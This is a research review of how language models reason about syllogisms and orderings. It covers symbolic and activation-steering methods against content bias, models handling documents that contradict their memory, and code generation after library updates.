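Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues (2026), in *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, achieved a perfect score without asking a language model to judge any argument. They used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to replace the three terms of each syllogism with letters. For example, the valid argument that dolphins live in the desert would become "All A are B. All C are A. All C are B." The invalid argument that roses are flowers because both need water would become "All A are B. All C are B. All C are A."

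A short program, the parser, then classified each sentence as "all", "no", "some" or "some are not" and noted the positions of the term that the premises share. Each of an argument's three sentences can be any of the four types, and the shared term can be arranged in four ways, so there are 4³ × 4 = 256 possible forms, of which 24 are valid. The program looked up each argument's form in a table of those 24, which includes the form of the dolphin argument but not that of the rose argument.

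Fu, He and colleagues (2026), in *YNJTC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, also achieved a perfect score on the English task by looking up valid forms in a table. Kartáč and colleagues used a theorem prover instead, and had the small model Qwen3 4B translate the sentences into logical formulas. Akinfaderin and Diallo (2026), in *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11*, took a majority vote among five combinations of model and prompt, but used a logic solver to decide when the vote was three to two.

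The table compares versions of three of these systems. The Gemini results are from the English test, the Qwen results from 500 training problems, and the voting results from all 960 training problems.

| Language model | What decides validity | Accuracy (percent) | CE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | The model | 98.4 | 2.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Table of valid forms | 100 | 0 |
| Qwen3 4B | The model, from the original sentences | 84.2 | 14.7 |
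| Qwen3 4B | The model, from logical formulas | 79.2 | 20.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | Theorem prover | 95.8 | 2.3 |
| Five voters | Majority vote | 93.4 | 3.4 |
| Five voters | Majority vote, with a solver for close votes | 94.3 | 2.9 |
| None voting | Solver alone, after a model has extracted the structure | 74.7 | 26.3 |

A table of valid forms contains no content words such as "dolphins" or "roses", so once the translation is correct, plausibility cannot affect the answer. This removes the bias because the language model no longer does the inference. The perfect score shows that Gemini 3 Flash can identify the structure of these sentences, but not that it reasons any better about what follows from them.

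Writing the problem in logical notation did not help Qwen3 4B to solve it either. The prover reached 96 percent accuracy on the model's formulas, but the model reached only 79 percent when it judged them itself. The formulas still contained words such as "computer" as names, so this was not a test of reasoning without content.

Content could still influence the translation, and translation errors can look like a content effect. The solver used by Akinfaderin and Diallo was right on about 98 percent of invalid arguments but only 52 percent of valid ones. Plausibility made little difference within either group, so nearly all of its CE of 26 came from answering "invalid" too often. The errors arose when the model extracted the structure. For example, one premise was that there are no humans that are not made of glass, which means that all humans are made of glass, but the model treated it as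 a "no" statement. Such a mistake usually makes a valid argument invalid but seldom makes an invalid one valid.

Using the solver only for close votes limited this damage. The solver overturned 30 majority decisions, 19 of them correctly, for a net gain of eight right answers in 960. The fall in CE from 3.4 to 2.9 was smaller than the usual variation between the five parts of the data, so it is weak evidence that bias fell.

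### Symbols that the model uses itself

Training with symbols reveals more about the model, because the model still gives the verdict. In *dutirshlee at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on syllogisms with placeholders in place of some real-world terms. The model reached 96.3 percent accuracy with a CE of 2.15. An unbiased system with that accuracy would have an expected CE of about 3 on the English test, so no content effect was detectable.

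The same is true of Gemini 3 Flash without the lookup table. Its CE of 2.1 is about what chance would produce at its accuracy. The table corrected its few remaining errors but had no measurable bias to remove. Strong models may need little help with short syllogisms. However, Gemini 3 Flash can reason before answering, so its results may not reflect direct answers.

Replacing words with symbols removes familiar associations, but a model must also be able to work with the new notation. In an early test by Muhamad and colleagues, accuracy was 92 percent with the original wording, 99 percent with sentences such as "All A are B", and 97 percent with first-order logic. Another formal notation, which writes statements as predicates and arguments, lowered it to 77 percent. *SEF-CLGC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes small models trained on a mixture of ordinary and logical language, without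 an outside solver. The training reduced their content bias, but the best model scored only 27.8.

### Steering towards validity

Steering changes a model's internal activity without changing the prompt. Valentino and colleagues had each model judge 2,400 training syllogisms. They took its average activity on the syllogisms it judged correctly and subtracted its average activity on those it judged wrongly. When the model judged new arguments, they added a multiple of this difference to its activity about three quarters of the way through its layers.

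Without solved examples in the prompt, this steering reduced the measured content effect in six of the eight models. Accuracy rose from 58 to 74 percent in Llama 3.2 1B, but only from 89 to 90 percent in Qwen2.5-7B. In both models, the best multiple was negative, so steering moved their activity towards the average for wrong answers, which means the direction can't simply represent sound reasoning. Valentino and colleagues found that negative multiples generally improved accuracy on valid arguments and positive ones on invalid arguments. The steering seems mainly to have changed how readily the models answered "valid", which can lower the measured content effect by evening out accuracy between valid and invalid arguments.

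Fixed steering did not help the other two models, so the researchers chose the direction separately for each argument. They compared the model's activity with stored, labelled examples from training. If most of the closest examples were valid arguments, they steered towards "valid", and otherwise towards "invalid". Accuracy in Llama 3.2 3B rose from 78 to 93 percent. The model's activity must have contained information about validity that its ordinary answers did not reflect. But the comparison had in effect classified each argument before the steering began, so the gain doesn't show that the model itself became better at logic.

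### Steering towards an abstract version

Maraia and colleagues tried to separate form from content more directly. They paired each English syllogism with a version in which letters replaced the content words, and recorded the model's activity on both. They then trained a small network, called an Abstractor, for each of five or six layers near or beyond the middle of the model. Each Abstractor learned to predict the activity on an abstract version from the activity on the original.

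At answer time the method works in three steps:

1. The model processes the syllogism normally, and the researchers record its activity at the last token.
2. The Abstractors turn this record into a target for each chosen layer.
3. The model processes the syllogism again, while the researchers blend its activity with the targets. The share taken from the target grows from zero at the start of the syllogism to a maximum at the end.

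The best maximum was usually between 40 and 60 percent. Across the six models, the average English score combining accuracy and belief bias rose from 58.1 to 97.0, compared with 72.0 for written reasoning. Although the Abstractors had learned only from English, they also raised the average score from 47.8 to 85.6 in six other widely used languages, including Chinese and Russian. In Bengali, Swahili and Telugu, the average rose from 52.0 to 68.4.

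Steering did more than remove content, however. All six models did better on steered English problems than on the abstract versions steering was supposed to imitate. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, got 83 percent of the abstract syllogisms right, but about 96 percent of the originals when steered. If steering had only hidden the meaning of the words, accuracy should have been no higher than on the abstract versions.

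The training method probably explains the extra accuracy. For each original, the researchers chose a target of the same validity that the model had judged correctly. They also trained the Abstractor to keep its prediction away from an example of the opposite validity. The Abstractor could therefore learn to tell valid arguments from invalid ones and pass the result to the model. In a separate test, the researchers used the correct answer to choose between an Abstractor for valid arguments and one for invalid arguments, and accuracy rose to about 100 percent in the widely used languages. Steering can evidently determine the model's answer, so high accuracy alone does not show that the model worked out the answer itself.

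The syllogisms also had only 24 logical forms, and the researchers did not reserve any of these forms for testing, so an Abstractor might have learned to recognise them. Testing it on forms it had not been trained on would show whether it had learned something more general.

The published scores imply that Qwen2.5-7B was right on about 81 percent of the original syllogisms, with a gap of about 37 points between problems where logic and belief agreed and those where they conflicted. When letters replaced the familiar terms, the gap almost vanished, but accuracy rose only to 83 percent. Familiar content had therefore affected which problems the model got wrong more than how many. The remaining errors reflected a preference for answering "invalid", since the model was right on 95 percent of invalid abstract arguments and 72 percent of valid ones.

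### Side effects of steering

A method that suppresses meaning may harm tasks that depend on it. Maraia and colleagues checked this with perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text. Perplexity rose by no more than about 5 percent at the best steering strengths, but by more than 10 percent when blending exceeded 80 percent. On multilingual exam questions, accuracy fell more in factual subjects such as geography than in abstract algebra and formal logic. The smaller losses in logic suggest that the method is selective, but one would expect a general improvement in reasoning to raise accuracy there.

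The method also processes every problem twice. It requires access to the model's internal activity, so outsiders cannot use it on a closed model. But it leaves the weights unchanged, and users can switch it off for factual questions.

The earlier method of Valentino and colleagues had mixed side effects. Perplexity on English text rose by 2 percent in Llama 3.2 1B and 4 percent in Qwen2.5-7B, but by 9 percent in Gemma 2 9B. They also tested the three models on problems from PrOntoQA, Saparov and He's generator, which require chains of deductions. Accuracy rose from 50 to 54 percent in Llama and from 54 to 56 percent in Qwen, both close to chance. It fell from 62 to 52 percent in Gemma.

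### What remains to be tested on orderings

Neither steering study tested ordering problems. The closest task was PrOntoQA, whose chains link categories, not sizes. SemEval's task contained only syllogisms. Russin and colleagues did alter a model's activity on orderings, but they erased remembered ranks to find out what the model used, not to improve its answers.

With a parser, a program could easily solve ordering problems. It would extract each "larger than" statement, build the chain and find the answer in it. A perfect score from such a system would be even weaker evidence about a language model's reasoning than a perfect score on syllogisms.

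The random-string problems of Liu and colleagues partly test the effect of replacing the items with symbols. They were easier than reversed problems but harder than congruent ones, so hiding object names should help when stored knowledge is misleading and hurt when it is correct. A model could also assign short, distinct labels itself before answering.

To test steering, researchers could pair each ordering with a version that uses letters, train Abstractors on shuffled problems, and test them on congruent and reversed problems with new objects and longer chains. If steering only removed content, accuracy on both kinds of problem should move towards accuracy on the lettered version, so accuracy on congruent problems might fall. If accuracy on both ended up well above that level, the Abstractors would be contributing to the answer themselves.

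## When documents contradict what a model remembers

People often give a language model a document and ask questions about it. Many products automatically search for relevant pages and add them to the prompt, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. A document may contradict what the model learned in training, as the premises of a reversed ordering do.

The results on orderings are an uncertain guide to how models handle documents. A single sentence often answers a question about a document, while most questions about a reversed ordering require the model to combine several false premises. The right response can also differ. A reasoning problem is meant to be solved from its premises, so preferring memory is an error, but when a document is wrong, the remembered answer may be better. The right response to a document depends largely on whether the user wants the model to extract what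 the text says, combine it with what the model knows, or answer from memory despite the text.

### The same contradiction in different tasks

Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, compared these demands while keeping the facts the same. They started with questions that had at least two acceptable answers, each with its own supporting passage, and asked each model, in several wordings, whether each answer was correct. They kept a question only if the model consistently accepted one answer and rejected the other, and treated the accepted answer as the model's memory. Each model therefore had its own test set, from 177 questions for OLMo2-7B to 7,250 for GPT-5.2, a model they added in a later version of the paper.

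The models received three kinds of passage. The first agreed with the model's memory. The second was a real passage that supported a different answer, which made the contradiction plausible. The third was a passage that GPT-4o had rewritten to contradict the memory implausibly. If a model answers from memory that the US Navy adopted the Whitehead torpedo in 1892, for example, 1894 is a plausible alternative and 1752 is not.

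In one task, the model had to copy the sentence that answered the question. In two others, it chose among four options, using only the passage in one and ignoring the passage in favor of its own knowledge in the other. The table gives the results for the five open-weight models. Each cell lists the scores with an agreeing passage, a plausible contradiction and an implausible one, in that order. Copying scores give partial credit for overlapping text, and the others are percentages of correct choices.

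| Model | Copy a sentence | Answer only from the passage | Answer only from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 77 / 77 / 85 | 65 / 29 / 38 | 63 / 18 / 51 |
| OLMo2-7B | 54 / 66 / 74 | 57 / 49 / 55 | 56 / 12 / 31 |
| OLMo2-13B | 67 / 67 / 73 | 26 / 16 / 5 | 58 / 32 / 50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75 / 71 / 80 | 79 / 47 / 43 | 83 / 49 / 63 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 78 / 80 / 81 | 87 / 70 / 42 | 77 / 26 / 48 |

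Contradictions between the passage and a model's memory did little harm to copying, and implausible contradictions were associated with higher scores. In the other two tasks, every model did worse when the passage contradicted its memory. The answer formats may partly explain this difference, because a model can earn partial credit for a copied sentence but not for a wrong choice.

GPT-5.2 had the largest fall in accuracy when it was told to ignore the passage and answer from memory. It fell 55.5 points, from 89.2 percent with an agreeing passage to 33.7 percent with a plausible contradiction, which means that it relied on the text too much. With an implausible contradiction, its accuracy was 71.8 percent. It could also rely on the text too little. When it had to answer only from the passage, it was about 31 points less accurate with an implausible contradiction than with an agreeing passage.

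An answer scored as wrong in the memory task was not necessarily false. The plausible contradictions came from real sources, and some questions, such as whether people can treat a toothache at home, have no settled answer. GPT-5.2 may have changed its answer for a good reason, though it still failed to follow the instruction.

The evidence that memory interferes with answers from the passage is less consistent. In a separate test of differently worded instructions, Mistral-7B scored 45 percent with agreeing passages and 58 percent with plausible contradictions when the wording was neutral. This reverses the main result, although Sun and colleagues describe the pattern as unchanged. In the memory task, contradictions lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy in both tests. It is also unclear whether the models answered directly, because the paper says they explain before they choose, but the printed prompts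 ask for the choice first.

Models had the most trouble reporting a disagreement. Another task required them to give both the passage's answer and the one they remembered. With plausible contradictions, the five open-weight models chose exactly the right pair in 0 to 2 percent of cases. Failing to recall their own answer cannot be the only reason, because four of these models did no better when the prompt contained a passage supporting each answer. They usually named only one answer.

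Adding an explanation to a plausible contradiction made most models rely on the passage more, whatever the task. Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy rose from 70 to 86 percent when it had to use the passage and fell from 26 to 4 percent when it had to ignore it. A method that makes a model follow documents more closely can therefore make it worse at ignoring false ones.

### Why studies disagree

Early findings seemed to conflict on whether models answer from memory or from the text. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, replaced the correct name in a passage with another and found that models relied too much on memory. Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, used fluent passages written to support a different answer, and models usually gave the answer those passages supported. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three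 Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, puts the share of answers from memory at about 47 percent in the first study and the share from the text at about 96 percent in the second.

Jeripity Venkata attributes the difference to how coherent the passages were. If someone replaces "Warsaw" with "London" in an article about Poland's capital, the rest of the article still describes Warsaw. A passage written from scratch has no such inconsistencies. This explanation is plausible, but the two studies also used models from different years, and he did not vary coherence in his own experiments.

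Fouilhé and colleagues compared a single false sentence with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens. The passage made the answer given in the text more probable in all 31 of their models, by a median of 19 percentage points. Length alone could account for some of this increase. In Pythia 2.8B, a small research model, placing unrelated prose about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the share of answers that matched the text from 29 to 93 percent. But unrelated prose had the opposite effect in many models from other families, so length cannot explain the whole result.

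Studies also differ in whether the model answers before it sees the document. Jeripity Venkata asked five models 450 questions about facts such as who directed a film. He used the number of visits to a subject's Wikipedia page to estimate how often the fact appeared in the model's training data. In one test, a sentence with a false answer came just before the question. In another, the model first answered without the sentence, then saw it and answered again. In a third, with 100 of the questions, he told the models to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors. The table shows the percentage of questions to which each model gave the false answer.

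| Model | False sentence before the question | After its own answer, obscure subjects | After its own answer, well-known subjects | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98 | 95 | 71 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99 | 95 | 72 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98 | 96 | 95 | 12 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85 | 85 | 54 | 51 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96 | 64 | 43 | 71 |

Most of the models accepted nearly every false sentence when it came before their own answer. When it came afterward, four of the five resisted more often if the subject was well known. Some of that difference may reflect ignorance, because a model that only guessed has little reason to keep its answer. GPT-5.5 got the most questions right without a document, at 62 percent. In the second test, the models were also told that a new source disagreed, so the results don't fully separate the effect of having already answered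 from the effect of the wording.

The instruction made the largest difference. When told to use only the document, all five models gave the false answer essentially every time. GPT-5.5's 6 percent in the last column looks very different from GPT-5.2's collapse in *Task Matters*, but the tests also differed. GPT-5.5's test used single sentences about mostly settled facts and warned of errors, while *Task Matters* used real passages about questions with more than one defensible answer.

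Strong memories can make a model less likely to accept a false sentence even if it has not answered first. When the false sentence came before the question, Llama 4 Maverick accepted 95 percent of those about obscure subjects but only 72 percent of those about well-known ones. Fouilhé and colleagues likewise found that 17 of their 31 models relied more on memory for countries that people write about often, though Qwen3-32B, the largest model they tested, did not. They also tested the models without a false statement in the prompt. Some small models never gave a book's real author because they had never learned it, so their apparent trust in the text was partly due to having no memory that contradicted it.

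How often a fact changes may also matter. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, describes experiments in which documents were less persuasive about changing facts than about fixed ones. That is unfortunate, because changing facts most need updating. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect when he measured change by the number of edits to a subject's database entry, but his questions were mostly about facts that do not change.

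When a prompt contains several documents, a model's answer also depends on whether they agree with its memory and with one another. Xie and colleagues found that models favoured their remembered answer when part of the evidence supported it. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) reports that when documents disagree, models prefer credible sources, but that repeating a claim can reverse this preference. Instructions did not reliably prevent the reversal. A repeated claim may still be false, because several pages can copy the same mistake.

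These experiments may exaggerate how often the problem arises. Augenstein reports that contradictions with memory are rare in documents that real searches return, and that models reject such documents less often than artificial tests suggest.

### Copying one statement and combining several

A model that accepts a false sentence 98 percent of the time can repeat the sentence, but it may not be able to reason from it or even have understood the passage. *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers altered passages so that they no longer supported an answer. Models largely ignored the changes and still gave a plausible name from the passages.

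In an ordering problem, a model can answer by copying a premise only when the question is about neighbouring items. *CRiT-QA* (2026) makes a similar distinction among tests with false information, many of which change a single fact or put a false assumption in the question but don't test a whole chain of reasoning.

In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) tested both abilities on the same documents. They took the introductions to 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects, such as the Apollo programme, and wrote 12 questions about each. Some answers were stated in the text, while others required arithmetic, reasoning about dates or some other inference. The researchers then replaced the names, numbers and dates with invented ones, using rules that kept totals and timelines consistent.

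The invented documents resemble random-string problems, since the model has learned nothing about their subjects that could help or mislead it. When the answer depended on the replaced details, all nine models scored 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points lower on reasoning questions than they did with the real documents. Accuracy also fell by 1.9 to 9.3 points on extraction questions, whose answers are stated in the document. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost more on reasoning (7.8 points) than on extraction (3.1), but GPT-OSS-120B lost about 8 points on both. Familiar content can therefore help a model with extraction as well as reasoning.

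Unfamiliar names may explain part of the lower scores on the invented document by making it harder to read, but they probably don't explain all of it. Some reasoning questions had the same answer in both versions, and only three of the nine models did significantly worse on these with the invented document. If reading difficulty were the main cause, scores on these questions should have fallen about as much as on the others, unless these questions were easier to begin with.

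Replacing only some of the details brings the documents closer to contradicting what the model remembers, because familiar names then appear in false statements. Accuracy was lowest when about half the details were invented, and it partly recovered when all of them were.

On reasoning questions about the fully invented documents, only 1.0 to 3.2 percent of the models' wrong answers matched the answer from the original article. Tighidet and colleagues conclude that direct recall is not the main cause of the errors. But a question about an invented space programme contains few cues that could prompt recall of Apollo, so these documents are a weak test of recall. The same count for the half-changed documents would be more informative.

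More reasoning did not remove the advantage of real documents either. OLMo-3-7B-Think, which reasons in writing, beat its non-reasoning counterpart by 15.0 points on real documents and 12.6 on invented ones. GPT-OSS-20B scored 3.1 points higher on real documents than on invented ones at low reasoning effort, and 4.4 points higher at high effort. These results are compatible with the large gains from written reasoning on reversed orderings, where remembered facts favor the wrong answer, because a model that reasons for longer can still benefit from what it remembers when the documents are real.

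Researchers could measure how a conflict with memory affects a model's ability to combine premises by putting a reversed ordering into an ordinary document and asking three questions. Asking for the document's order of two neighbouring items tests copying, asking for its order of two distant items tests combining, and asking for the real order of the same distant pair tests memory despite the text. If a model did well on the first and third questions but failed the second, neither always following memory nor always following the document would explain the failure.

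### Programming with outdated knowledge

When software documentation contradicts what a model remembers, the documentation is usually right because the model's memory is out of date. New versions of libraries, which are collections of ready-made functions, often rename functions or change how they work. A model trained before an update may keep writing code for the old version. SciPy, for example, removed scipy.histogram in favor of numpy.histogram.

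Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, collected 270 such updates to Python libraries and tested 11 models whose training data predated the updates. With only a short description of the update, the models at least partly adopted it in 75 percent of their programs on average, and 43 percent of those programs ran. Adding the full documentation raised these figures to 93 and 66 percent.

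When the models were asked to reason first and then check their code against the instructions, the share of programs that ran rose to about 74 percent. Most of the improvement came from the checking. GPT-4o mini, the strongest model in the study, adopted the update and wrote a working program in 57 percent of all 270 tasks with the description, 72 percent with documentation, and 80 percent with documentation, reasoning and checking.

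To write this code, a model has to combine the new instructions with what it learned about programming in training. Changes to existing functions were the hardest updates. Even with documentation, only 58 percent of the programs that adopted these changes ran. Models often used the right function but didn't account for a change to its parameters, the settings a programmer passes to it.

Outdated memory explains only some of the failures. With documentation, reasoning and checking, the 11 models failed to adopt the update in 195 of 2,970 programs. Only 29 percent of those used the old function, alone or mixed with the new one, although some of the others may also have followed remembered patterns. Among programs that adopted the update but did not run, 48 percent failed for reasons unrelated to it. Ashik and colleagues did not include comparable tasks with unchanged functions, so their results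 do not show how often these models write faulty code when nothing contradicts their memory.

In an earlier study, *That's Deprecated!*, Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025) used invented updates. They had three Llama 3 models solve a programming problem, then told them that a function or operator in their solution was deprecated, meaning that programmers should no longer use it. The models mostly used it again. The larger models followed the new information more often than the smallest did, whereas on questions about capital cities they relied more on memory. Ignoring the prompt was sometimes reasonable, since the models were least likely to give up basic Python operators, which still worked and are very unlikely to be withdrawn.
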